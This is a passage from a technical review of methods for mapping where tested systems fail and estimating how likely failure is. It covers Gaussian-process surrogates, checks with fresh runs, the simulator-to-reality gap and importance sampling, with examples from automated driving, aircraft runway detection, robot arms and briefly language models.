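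Runs can disprove these assumptions, for example if far more than 5 per cent of new results fall outside the surrogate's 95 per cent intervals, but they cannot prove them. A fault that makes the vehicle swerve only between two tested headings changes neither the results nor the length scale fitted to them. More runs narrow the gaps between tested headings, but a fault could still lie in one of the gaps that remain.

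Gotovos and colleagues call the task "a hopeless endeavor" unless one makes assumptions about the function. Support for those assumptions has to come from outside the runs, such as from a physical limit on how quickly the outcome can change with the test conditions. Such a limit is harder to establish when a neural network controls the vehicle, because a small change in the network's input can sometimes change its output a great deal. The smoothness assumption is false in simulations with jumps, like those of Betti and colleagues.

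### Checking the map with fresh runs

The tester can check the map without relying on the surrogate's assumptions by drawing new test conditions at random, recording what the map predicts for each, and then making the runs. The tester keeps these runs out of the model until the check is over.

If the map's error rate were 5 per cent, the probability of 59 correct predictions in a row would be

0.95^59 = 0.048.

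At higher error rates it would be even lower. After 59 correct predictions, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent. At three minutes per run, the check takes about three hours, regardless of the number of parameters. Stricter limits need more runs:

| Error rate to rule out | Runs needed with no wrong prediction |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
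| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. Allowing for one wrong prediction raises the number required from 59 to 93. But a tester who plans 59 runs, sees an error and only then decides to continue no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

A map can have a low error rate over the whole space and still be useless. If failures make up 1 per cent of the space, a map that labels everything as safe is wrong only 1 per cent of the time and has a 55 per cent chance of passing the 59-run check. Drawing the 59 runs from the region that the map labels as safe is therefore better. If all 59 succeed, the tester has 95 per cent confidence that less than 5 per cent of that region fails. A second sample, from the region labelled as failures, can show whether the map is too cautious.

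The result holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the runs. The controller tested by Chandra Shekar and colleagues shows how much a rate can depend on this. It had a reported success rate of 90.11 per cent on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. On the grid of 1,152 combinations, only 18.7 per cent of the manoeuvres met the same criterion, and 16.9 per cent also left the car settled enough for normal driving to resume. (The grid varied two of the controller's own switching points as well as the weather and the starting state, so the road conditions do not account for the whole drop.)

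The runs chosen by active learning cannot replace this check. A Gaussian process without noise reproduces every run it was fitted to, so it would score 100 per cent on those runs even if the rest of the map were wrong. Leaving out each run in turn and predicting it from the others avoids that problem, but the score still depends on where the runs are. Most lie near the predicted boundary, where predictions are hardest, so they can make the map look worse than it is. If the runs have missed a failure region, they also make the map look better than it is. The two errors need not cancel, and reweighting the runs usually cannot correct them, because most selection rules give the neglected places no chance of being selected.

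After the check, the tester can add the fresh runs to the model. This usually improves the map, but the new map needs a new check. Yeh also recommends coverage checks or independent validation samples for systems whose ways of failing are unknown, but has not tested how well these work. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists stopping rules, the remaining risk and the effect of simulator accuracy as unsettled questions in the testing of automated vehicles.

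### From the simulator to the real system

Even a perfect map of a simulator can be wrong about the real system. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something obtained in simulation and its real counterpart, and notes that this gap can change the verdicts of individual tests. New runs in the same simulator cannot reveal the gap.

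Suppose the vehicle drifts outwards by 0.25 metres per degree on the real runway, instead of the simulated 0.2. The real boundary is then

offset + 0.25 × heading = 10.

At 30 degrees, the largest safe offset falls from 4 metres to 2.5, and each failure region is about 50 per cent larger than on the map. In general, the boundary moves by roughly the simulator's error in g divided by the slope of g, so a small error moves it furthest where g changes slowly with the conditions.

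A few physical tests near the predicted boundary can measure such a shift, especially if the tester records the distance as well as whether the test passed or failed. If the simulator predicts 9 metres and the real vehicle reaches 10.1, the predicted boundary is too far out at that point. Tests at several places along the boundary show whether the shift is similar everywhere. They cannot replace a random check, because they cannot detect a failure region elsewhere that exists only in reality. A random check also needs more than a few tests, since five that all agreed with the map would rule out only error rates above 45 per cent.

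*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated cases with runs of a real automated car on a test track. The car turned right while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated. The cases differed in when the dummy started, how far it walked before stopping and how long it waited. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were run eight times on the track, and five of those runs were unsafe. Cases that were safe in simulation were run 15 times, and 14 of those runs were safe. The exception was a marginal case. Simulation and track agreed less well on distances than on whether a run was safe. In one case, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

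*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of the disturbances that made a small wheeled robot fail in simulation also did so on the physical robot, but the simulation missed a third of the physical failures, 28 in all. The simulator was more reliable when it predicted failure than when it predicted safety, the reverse of the track tests. The physical circuit was tighter than the simulated one, so the robot had less room to recover and left its track sooner. Because the gap can run in either direction, testers have to measure whether each simulator is too strict or too lenient.

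The gap between simulation and reality also differs between performance measures. Chandra Shekar and colleagues used simulation to select safe conditions for trials with a real Mini Cooper. The simulated change of heading, sideways slip and rate of turning (adjusted for speed) matched the real ones, but the measures of force and body roll did not. A boundary defined by how far the car turns may therefore hold for the real car, while one defined by a limit on roll would need physical data.

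Engineers can find out which part of a simulation causes a mismatch with reality by replacing its parts with real ones step by step. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared pure simulation, two setups that mixed real and virtual components, and fully real tests on a small-scale vehicle. The comparison separated differences in actuation, perception and driving behaviour, and identified conditions under which failures in one kind of test did not occur in another. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly said that a simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor effects are hard to reproduce.

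Some developers now replace the conventional simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras would show after each action. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven such models reproduce the boundary between success and failure. They chose pairs of similar scenes, differing for example in the position of an object, for which a robot's success rate dropped from one scene to the other in a conventional simulator. They then measured the drop in each world model. On one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2 per cent of the responses understated the change. A map made with such a model would blur the boundary or leave it out. Because the reference was also a simulator, the comparison does not measure how closely the simulator or the world models match a real robot.

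## From the boundary to a probability of failure

A boundary map shows where a system fails. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, often has to state how likely failure is as well. For that, the tester also needs a distribution p(x) of the conditions that the system will meet in use. The failure probability is the share of this distribution that lies in the failure region:

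p_F = ∫ 1{g(x) > t} p(x) dx,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the vehicle's offsets and headings are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 2 metres and 8 degrees. Failure depends on the sum offset + 0.2 × heading, which then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.6²) = 2.56 metres. A start fails if this sum is more than 10 metres, or 3.9 standard deviations, from zero in either direction. If the formula also holds for the few starts outside the tested rectangle, p_F is 0.000094, or 1 in 10,600, compared with 1 in 12 when all starts in the rectangle were equally likely.

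### The cost of plain sampling

Without the formula, the obvious method is to draw M conditions from p, run them all and count the failures. The standard error of the estimated probability is √(p_F(1 − p_F)/M). Setting it to a tenth of p_F gives

M = 100 (1 − p_F) / p_F,

which is 999,900 runs for a probability of 1 in 10,000. At three minutes per run, they would take 5.7 years. However rare failures are, the tester has to collect about 100 of them, because a count of 100 rare events varies by about √100 = 10. For the same accuracy at 1 in 100,000, *SCARCE* (2026), which deals with rare errors of image classifiers and language models, puts the cost at about 10 million runs.

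### Sampling the surrogate

Since the surrogate model takes almost no time to run, the tester can draw millions of conditions from p and estimate the probability of failure as the fraction that the surrogate labels as failures. Drawing more conditions can make the sampling error as small as the tester likes, but it does not reduce any error caused by mistakes in the predicted boundary.

A small shift in the boundary greatly changes the estimated probability of failure when the boundary is far out in the tail of p. If the surrogate places both of the vehicle's boundaries at 9.5 metres instead of 10, the estimate more than doubles, from 1 in 10,600 to 1 in 4,800. If the surrogate misses the left-hand failure region, the estimate is half the true value. The calculated standard error reflects neither mistake because it covers only sampling error.

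### Aiming real runs with importance sampling

*Importance sampling* uses real runs but draws them from a different distribution q, the *proposal*, which makes failures common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

p̂_F = (1/B) Σ w(xᵢ) 1{g(xᵢ) > t}, with w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where B is the number of runs. A condition that q makes 2,000 times as likely as p does counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The average is correct for any q that gives some probability to every condition that can fail, but its spread depends heavily on q.

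If the tester shifts the distribution of the vehicle's sum to centre on the right-hand boundary, about half the runs fail, and a failure exactly at the boundary has a weight of about 1/2,000. About 440 runs are then enough to estimate the probability of right-hand failures to within 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 2.1 million runs to estimate it as accurately.

The same proposal almost never produces a left-hand failure, because the left-hand boundary is now 7.8 standard deviations from the proposal's centre. The estimate therefore settles at half the true value, while the standard error calculated from the runs is still about 10 per cent. The estimator is unbiased in theory, because a left-hand failure would have a weight of about 8 billion to make up for its rarity. If one occurred among the 440 runs, the estimated probability would jump to 18 million.

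Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this is a general danger in examples of this form. As the failure regions move further out, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the runs usually looks reasonable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, where a proposal that neglects some likely failures produces extreme weights and sometimes causes the estimate to collapse.

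Arief and colleagues address this by calculating an upper limit for p_F instead of p_F itself. They train a classifier that may label successes as failures but never the reverse, and spread the proposal over every part of the region it labels as failure. The guarantee assumes that if the system fails under one condition, it also fails when any parameter of that condition is raised. Their follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), calls this geometric assumption a first step towards a theory for black-box systems. The vehicle's right-hand failure region satisfies the assumption, but the two regions together do not, since a vehicle that fails on the left succeeds if it starts further right, closer to the centre.

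The best possible proposal is p restricted to the failure region. Every weight then equals p_F, so one run would give the exact answer, but constructing this proposal requires knowing p_F. To approximate it with a surrogate, the tester draws a large sample from p, keeps the conditions that the surrogate labels as failures, fits a mixture of normal distributions to them and draws the conditions for the real runs from that mixture. Because the real system determines whether each run fails, a misplaced boundary mainly increases the spread of the estimate instead of biasing it.

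This works only if the surrogate has found the failure regions. Cole and colleagues tested the method on a three-parameter function with six failure regions. A surrogate fitted to 200 evenly spread runs often missed some of them, and further importance-sampling runs then barely improved the estimate. When the entropy rule chose 170 of the 200 runs, the estimate was better from the start and kept improving with more importance-sampling runs.

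### Why not spend every run on the boundary?

Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, consider importance sampling too erratic for budgets of a few hundred runs. Two testers with the same runs and results would report different probabilities if they had used different proposal distributions. The final estimate also ignores all the runs used to train the surrogate.

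They therefore sample the surrogate, but do not use the whole budget to refine its boundary. In a two-parameter example with a budget of 150 runs, the estimated probability of failure was no better after 150 runs than after 100. Their first stage searches for the boundary with an entropy-based rule. After every ten runs, they recalculate the estimate on the same fixed sample of M conditions drawn from p. The stage ends when two successive changes in the estimate are smaller than √(p̂_F(1 − p̂_F)/M), the sampling error that would remain even with a perfect surrogate. They also require a minimum number of observed failures, ten by default, so that the stage does not end with an estimate of zero before the search has found any failures.

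The second stage uses the remaining runs on the sampled conditions whose labels have the highest entropy. The results replace the surrogate's labels at those conditions, and the surrogate is refitted before the final count. The aim is to correct the labels most likely to be wrong. Taking the highest-entropy points is a poor way to search for a boundary, because the runs cluster.

They tested the design 30 times on each of four functions:

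| Function | Parameters | True failure probability | Budget | Runs for 10% accuracy by plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie | 2 | 0.000075 | 150 | 1.3 million |
| Ishigami | 3 | 0.00019 | 300 | 530,000 |
| Plateau | 4 | 0.00043 | 200 | 230,000 |
| Hartmann | 6 | 0.000010 | 600 | 10 million |

The two-stage design was more accurate than using every run to find the boundary, except on the Herbie function, where the two were about equal. Importance sampling's estimates were roughly right on average but varied the most between repetitions.

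The size of the sample may partly explain the exception. The Herbie sample contained 35 million conditions, about 2,600 of them failures, so correcting 50 labels could change the estimate by only 2 per cent. The Hartmann sample contained about 1,000 failures, so a few hundred corrections could change the estimate much more.

Booth and Renganathan also applied the design to the wing-section simulation described earlier, in which one run takes nearly 30 minutes without parallel computing. They used a deep Gaussian process and 500 runs, and did the exercise twice from different initial runs. The first stage stopped after 180 runs the first time and 160 the second, and the final estimates of the failure probability were 0.000337 and 0.000343. Plain sampling would need about 290,000 runs for 10 per cent accuracy.

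The two estimates differ by 2 per cent, less than the sampling error of about 3 per cent. This shows the procedure is repeatable, but the true probability is unknown, and both searches could have missed the same failure region. The second stage would not reveal such a region, because entropy is low wherever the surrogate gives success a high probability.

### Using the same runs twice

The case against importance sampling is weaker if the runs that train the surrogate also count towards the estimate. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, draw each batch of runs mostly from conditions that are both likely under p and likely to fail according to the surrogate. A small share of the runs comes directly from p, to look for missed regions. The estimate has two parts:

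- The weighted share of a very large sample that the surrogate labels as failures.
- A correction from the real runs, which adds the weight of each failure that the surrogate labels as a success and subtracts the weight of each success that it labels as a failure.

On a function with four failure regions, the first five runs missed three of them, but the search had found all four after 45 runs. For a loaded shaft with five parameters, fewer than 100 runs gave an accurate estimate of the failure probability, which was 0.0000047. The method beat conventional importance sampling with a separate training stage, but Renganathan and Booth did not compare it with their own two-stage design from 2025.

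The paper describes a correction that uses the same runs to which the surrogate was fitted. A Gaussian process without noise reproduces those runs exactly, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would be as biased as the surrogate. To correct the bias, the tester has to keep some runs out of the fit.

The runs drawn from p guarantee that the search eventually finds every region. But if a region has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it takes 10,000 such draws, on average, to hit it once. So in a search of a few hundred runs, finding rare regions depends mainly on the first runs and on the surrogate's uncertainty.

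### Bayesian safety validation and a runway detector

The methods above need a measured performance value, but a network that looks for a runway in a camera image either finds it or does not. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* for such pass-fail results. They fit a Gaussian process to transformed verdicts, so that it predicts a probability of failure P(x) at every point. In each round they choose three runs, each for a different purpose:

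1. To explore, they maximize σ(x) p(x)^(1/cr), where r is the number of the round and c is a constant. As r grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the search first explores likely conditions and later the whole space.
2. To refine the boundary, they maximize (P(x)(1 − P(x)) + 0.1 σ(x)) p(x)^(1/cr). The product P(x)(1 − P(x)) is largest where P(x) is one half.
3. To sample failures, they draw a point at random from p, restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure or comes close to it.

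For systems that give the same result every time, they then estimate p_F from the surrogate alone, on a grid of 500 × 500 points weighted by p. (For random systems, they weight the real results instead.)

They compared the three rules with designs that ignore earlier results, using 999 runs and the same kind of surrogate for each. These are the relative errors in the estimated failure probability, averaged over three repetitions where the design was random:

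| Failure regions | Uniform random | Latin hypercube | Sobol sequence | Grid | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in an unlikely part of the space | 26% | 45% | 51% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Two squares | 17% | 24% | 27% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three smooth regions | 4.9% | 10.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A Sobol sequence is another way to spread runs evenly. In the first problem, all the maps from evenly spread or random runs labelled more than 99 per cent of the space correctly, yet their failure probabilities were wrong by 26 to 58 per cent. Nearly all of the failure probability comes from the part of the failure region closest to the likely conditions, so a few mislabelled points there can make the estimate badly wrong even when the total misclassified volume is small.

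Moss and colleagues also tried each rule alone on the two squares, with 90 runs per search. Boundary refinement gave an error of 94 per cent because it concentrated on one square. Exploration gave 4.4 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for all three rules together. With only five repetitions, that difference is too small to show that the other two rules improve the estimate, though they did find far more failures.

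The detector is a convolutional neural network that marks the corners of a runway so that an aircraft can work out its position while landing. Moss and colleagues tested it on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. They varied the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. For p, they assumed that approach angles are normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that shorter distances are more likely. A run failed if the network missed the runway.

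Of 999 runs, 571 failed, in several separate regions. After weighting by p, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 runs and an error of about 40 per cent. It would need about 17,000 runs to reduce the error to 10 per cent, so the reduction in runs is large here, but much smaller than it would be for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The error of the 0.0058 estimate is unknown because nobody knows the detector's true failure probability.

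In 2023, Moss and colleagues reported that the method was supplementing work to certify the machine-learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It was used alongside the established procedures of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Two of the four authors worked for Xwing, which funded the research. Moss and colleagues caution that the estimated probability of failure depends largely on the assumed distribution of landing approaches, and suggest learning that distribution from recorded flights.

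### Mixing cheap and expensive simulators

Engineers often have fast, simplified simulators as well as an accurate one. *mfEGRA* (Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox, 2019) uses both kinds to find the boundary, then estimates the failure probability by sampling the surrogate. The surrogate has one Gaussian process for the accurate simulator and one for the difference between it and each fast simulator. Running a fast simulator therefore also changes the prediction for the accurate one, especially where the difference between them is predictable.

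At each step, the method first chooses a location, using a rule much like contour expected improvement. It then chooses the simulator whose run there should provide the most information per unit of computation, giving the most weight to information near the boundary.

Chaudhuri and colleagues compared this with an otherwise similar method that uses only the accurate simulator. These are the costs of reaching a median error below 0.1 per cent in the failure probability, counted in accurate runs:

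| Problem | Cost of a cheap run | Accurate simulator only | Mixed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test function, two parameters | 1/100 or 1/1,000 | 48 | 26 | 46% |
| Acoustic horn, three parameters | 1/40 | 25 | 19 | 24% |
| Same horn, locations drawn from p | 1/40 | 22 | 12 | 45% |
| Acoustic horn, four parameters, locations drawn from p | 1/40 | 48 | 25 | 48% |

They attribute the low saving in the second row to the low-fidelity runs, each of which needed a larger fraction of the compute of a high-fidelity run. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same simulators gave a 45 per cent saving in the third row, where the search considered only locations drawn from p.

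Using simplified simulators did not save much more than half the computation, even when their runs took almost none, because only the accurate simulator can locate the boundary exactly. In one search on the test function, the method used 21 accurate runs and 100 simplified ones, and did most of its exploring with the simplified simulators. This is risky if a simplified simulator leaves out a cause of failure. For example, a simulator without sun glare cannot reveal that a camera fails in glare, however many runs the tester makes. The failure probabilities in these tests were fairly high, from 0.7 to 38 per cent, so the tests provide little evidence about rare failures.

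### The assumed distribution and the missing regions

With the vehicle's boundary known exactly, the failure probability still depends on assumptions about its starts:

| Assumption | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Standard deviations of 2 metres and 8 degrees, independent | 1 in 10,600 |
| Offsets vary by 2.5 metres instead of 2 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Vehicles on the right tend to point right (correlation 0.5) | 1 in 730 |
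| Vehicles on the right tend to point left (correlation −0.5) | 1 in 20 million |

Collecting data reduces this uncertainty only slowly. If the tester estimates the two standard deviations from 1,000 recorded starts, random error in those estimates alone changes the failure probability by 25 to 30 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent error that a million runs were meant to achieve. The tester also can't confirm from these records that the distribution is normal far from its centre, where failures occur, because 1,000 starts will probably include none that fail.

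For automated driving, *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, describes a method that learns the distribution of traffic scenarios from real data. The method then estimates the failure probability in steps, each much more likely than the failure itself. For example, four steps with a probability of one tenth each give a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Practitioners said the main limitation was the large number of parameters in a scenario. More parameters also mean more correlations to estimate.

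The boundary does not depend on p, so the tester can recalculate the probability of failure for several plausible distributions without new runs and report the range. Each estimate is reliable only if the map is accurate where that distribution puts its weight. The two-stage design chooses its later runs for one particular p, so a very different distribution may put weight on parts of the boundary that the search never refined.

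The only way to check for failure regions that the search missed, without relying on the surrogate, is to draw the fresh sample described earlier, here from p within the part of the space labelled safe. To rule out missed failures with a total probability of 1 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. After 500 runs without a failure, the missed failures could still have a total probability of 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times higher than that target. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 from a few hundred runs therefore depends on the surrogate's assumption that nothing unexpected happens between the tested points, and a safety case that uses the estimate must include a separate justification for that assumption.

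## Boundary maps of automated driving and other learned systems

A boundary map of driving software usually covers one traffic scenario with a few adjustable numbers, such as speeds and starting distances. An early example, *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019), used Gaussian process classification to find the boundary between success and failure for an automated vehicle approaching a traffic jam. A Coventry University thesis, *Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for the Investigation of Critical Scenarios* (2022), tested active learning on three case studies and found it more efficient than a fixed test plan. Researchers have since applied similar methods to robot arms with learned controllers and to language models, with smaller gains in efficiency.

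### A pedestrian and a reversing car

Petrov, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *HiddenGems*, simulated a jaywalker crossing in front of an autonomous vehicle. They mapped the parameter values for which the vehicle met requirements on collisions, lane keeping and acceleration, separately and together. This took a sixth as many simulations as a parameter sweep. In a second scenario, a turn across traffic without a protecting signal, they found and corrected a failure with 86 per cent fewer simulations.

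A sweep is an easy baseline to beat, and the saving depends on the sweep's spacing. With two parameters, halving the spacing would double the saving without any improvement in the method, as in the EDGE comparison above.

Nikova, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs in Bayesian Active Learning for Feasible Region Identification*, describe a driving test in more detail. A car with automatic emergency braking drives past a row of parked cars, and one of them reverses into its path from behind another. The team varied the speed of the approaching car from 5 to 15 metres per second and that of the reversing car from 0 to 5. The performance measure was a severity score:

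| Severity | What happened |
|---|---|
| −1 | No collision, and the system did not brake |
| Between −1 and 0 | Braking prevented a collision (lower means a larger margin) |
| Between 0 and 1 | A collision, but braking reduced the impact |
| 1 | A collision without braking |

A run failed if it ended in a collision, which happened in 56 per cent of the parameter space. Each search used 20 initial runs and 100 more chosen by a selection rule, and the team repeated the search ten times for each rule. At two to three minutes per run, one search takes four to six hours. The 2,500-run grid that the team used to map severity over the whole space would take three and a half to five days.

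The two new rules treat exploring (measured by the surrogate's variance) and refining (measured by the probability that a run succeeds) as separate objectives. They combine the two with weights that change from run to run, so the search alternates between uncertain conditions and probable successes. About 54 of the 100 runs chosen this way succeeded, compared with 34 to 41 for rules aimed at the boundary. The extra successes are useful to engineers who want working designs as well as a map of the boundary.

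All seven rules produced almost equally accurate maps. Nikova and colleagues scored the maps by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for guessing, and is the same whether success or failure counts as positive. The final scores were between 0.87 and 0.89, which means about 6 per cent of the space had the wrong label if false alarms and missed failures were equally common. For a beam design with two parameters, the same rules scored above 0.99 on the stricter of two limits after 26 runs.

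Nikova and colleagues attribute the difference to jumps in the severity score. The score is −1 when the other car hardly moves and there is no collision, but it jumps above 0.5 when that car reverses slightly faster and there is a collision. The safe conditions also form two separate regions, one of which is this thin band at very low reversing speeds.

Part of the difficulty is how the score is defined. Every run without braking or a collision gets −1, whether the cars missed each other by 10 centimetres or 10 metres, so the surrogate gets no information about how close these runs came to a collision. Recording the smallest gap between the cars as well would provide it.

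### Runs without a result

Some performance measures are undefined in some runs. *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford, 2022) gives the example of an automated vehicle waiting to join a main road at a T-junction. The natural measure is the smallest gap to an approaching car after the vehicle joins, but there is no such gap if the vehicle keeps waiting.

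In their model, the approaching car starts at distance D and keeps a constant speed v, while the vehicle accelerates from rest at a rate a. The smallest gap is then

max(D − v² / (2a), 0).

The vehicle waits if it detects the other car and predicts too small a gap. It fails only when the other car is beyond sensor range but fast enough to come too close. Suppose the sensor range is 50 metres, the smallest safe gap is 10 metres and a is 3 metres per second squared:

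| Approaching car | Gap if the vehicle joins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m away at 12 m/s | 16 m | Joins safely |
| 40 m away at 15 m/s | 2.5 m | Sees the car and waits, so there is no gap to record |
| 60 m away at 15 m/s | 22.5 m | Joins safely |
| 60 m away at 18 m/s | 6 m | Does not see the car, joins and fails |

The failure region therefore has a gradual edge, where the gap shrinks to 10 metres, and an abrupt edge at 50 metres, where the vehicle starts to detect the car and failures give way to runs without a result.

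Sadeghi and colleagues handle this with two Gaussian processes. A classifier, fitted to all runs, gives the probability u that a run has no result. An ordinary Gaussian process, fitted only to the runs with a result, predicts the gap. The probability of failure is

P(x) = (1 − u(x)) × Φ((t − μ(x)) / σ(x)),

where t is the smallest safe gap. If the second model gives an 80 per cent chance of too small a gap, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the vehicle waits, P is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent. The next run goes to the candidate whose label is most likely to be wrong.

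Starting with 12 initial runs, the method stopped after an average of 81 runs and estimated a failure probability of 0.038, compared with an exact value of 0.0382. The team also tried replacing missing results with a fixed "safe" number, and using a classifier alone. Both approaches gave estimates close to the exact value, but neither had met the stopping rule after 150 chosen runs. The fixed number created an artificial jump in the data, which pushed the length scale towards very small values and left the surrogate uncertain almost everywhere.

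The fixed number did more harm on a simpler function with one parameter. The search stopped after about 20 runs with an estimate of 0.019, about half the true value of 0.037. The function has two failure regions of nearly equal size, and the reported F1 of 0.66 is consistent with a map that includes only one of them. The missing region was probably the one beside the runs without a result, because the artificial safe values there would hide it.

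These tests used formulas, so they show that the statistics work but not how real driving software behaves. The measure also doesn't count waiting as a failure, so a vehicle that never joins the road would get a perfect score. The tester therefore needs a second measure, such as waiting time.

### Time to collision or distance

Two measures can give different boundaries even when both have a value in every run. Suppose a slower car pulls in ahead of an automated car and keeps its speed, and the automated car immediately brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. The parameters are the initial gap G and the initial closing speed c, which is at most 15 metres per second. The gap shrinks by c²/15 metres before the cars' speeds match, so the smallest distance between them is G − c²/15.

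One tester requires this distance to stay at 5 metres or more. Another requires the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, to stay at 2 seconds or more. For these closing speeds it is lowest at the start, where it equals G/c. The two boundaries are

G = 5 + c²/15 and G = 2c.

| Closing speed | Gap needed for 5 metres | Gap needed for 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 5 m | Any gap |
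| 5 m/s | 6.7 m | 10 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.7 m | 20 m |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | 30 m |

A map of failures based on minimum distance differs from one based on time to collision. A car that pulls in 4 metres ahead with a closing speed of 1 metre per second fails the distance test but passes the time test, with 4 seconds to a collision. If it pulls in 15 metres ahead with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it passes the distance test because the cars never come closer than 8.3 metres, but fails the time test with only 1.5 seconds to a collision. If the tested gaps run from 0 to 40 metres, the two maps disagree over about 15 per cent of the parameter space. More runs would not reduce this disagreement, because each map is correct under its own definition of failure.

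Time to collision also has no finite value when the cars are not closing in on each other. If the software records a zero or an arbitrary large number for those runs, it creates the same kind of cliff as at the T-junction.

A continuous measure, where it is well defined, can still save many runs. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) uses the minimum time to collision and points out that a surrogate can start to model the boundary before any run has been critical. If the vehicle has to meet both a distance limit and a time limit, the combined boundary follows the distance limit up to a closing speed of about 2.8 metres per second and the time limit above that, with a kink where they meet. Nikova and colleagues avoid modelling such kinks by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each requirement and multiplying the probabilities of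 success.

### Robot arms

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent test on a learned system in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. They used a real robot arm controlled by π0, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained π0 further on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. The test conditions were the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, three table heights and three camera positions.

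For a reliable reference, they ran every combination the arm could reach, 2,331 trials in all, or 39 hours at about a minute each. They then replayed the results to compare active learning with random choice, allowing each method 100 trials per task. Active learning started from 30 random trials.

Most versions of active learning performed at least as well as random choice. They typically matched its best prediction error with 20 to 40 fewer trials, and its best score on a measure that also rewards realistic uncertainty with 50 to 65 fewer. Their results also varied less between repetitions, which matters to a tester who can run only one search. The best combination was a group of neural networks with a rule called BALD, which favours trials where each network is fairly confident but the networks disagree.

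The robot was scored on its progress. In the block task, it earned 0.5 for moving to within 10 centimetres of the block and 2 for grasping it. A tester can turn the predicted scores into a success-failure map by setting a threshold, such as 2, but none of the rules that Liao and colleagues tried uses a threshold. A rule aimed at the boundary might save more trials, but they did not test one.

The maps also showed how well the robot coped with conditions missing from its training. Its training examples covered two quarters of the table, two of the three table heights and two of the three camera positions. Performance fell most when the object was in the other quarters, slightly less with the new camera position, and least at the new height. The sizes of these changes differed greatly, though, with the object moving about 6 inches, the camera 2.5 feet and the table 1 inch. Combined changes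 reduced the score by roughly the sum of their separate effects. The robot also did much worse on the lowest table than on the highest, although it had trained on the same number of examples of each.

Choosing runs less carefully gains much less. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) simulated a robot arm that picks up objects by following a fixed script, with eight parameters including friction, mass and size. After 10,000 evenly spread runs, Kim found the range of each parameter in which 30 to 70 per cent of runs succeeded, then made 10,000 more runs where these ranges overlap.

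Kim then used logistic regression to predict failures. The probability that a failed run gets a higher predicted risk than a successful one rose only from 0.754 to 0.780. Kim did not compare this result with one from 10,000 further evenly spread runs, so even that gain may come from having more data. After 10,000 runs, further runs anywhere would also do little to improve a logistic regression with fewer than ten coefficients.

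Separate ranges also form a box, but Kim's own fitted boundary for friction μ and mass m in kilograms is slanted:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419 m) / (3.691 − 1.400 m).

An object of 0.1 kilograms needs a friction coefficient of 0.43 for an even chance of success, and one of 1 kilogram needs 0.82. (The paper gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not match its formula.)

### Language models and agents

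A test condition for a language model is a prompt or a task, which has no natural position in a parameter space. *ProEval* (2026) still uses the same definitions as boundary mapping. It fits a Gaussian process to an error score over the model's inputs and defines the failure region as the inputs whose score reaches a threshold. It also uses transfer learning to give the Gaussian process a better starting point than a few initial runs would.

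*AutoODD* (2025) lets a language-model agent propose inputs on which another model might fail. A Gaussian process tracks the tested inputs using a numerical representation of each, and overrides the agent's choice in a set share of steps. This worked better than letting the agent consult the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates.

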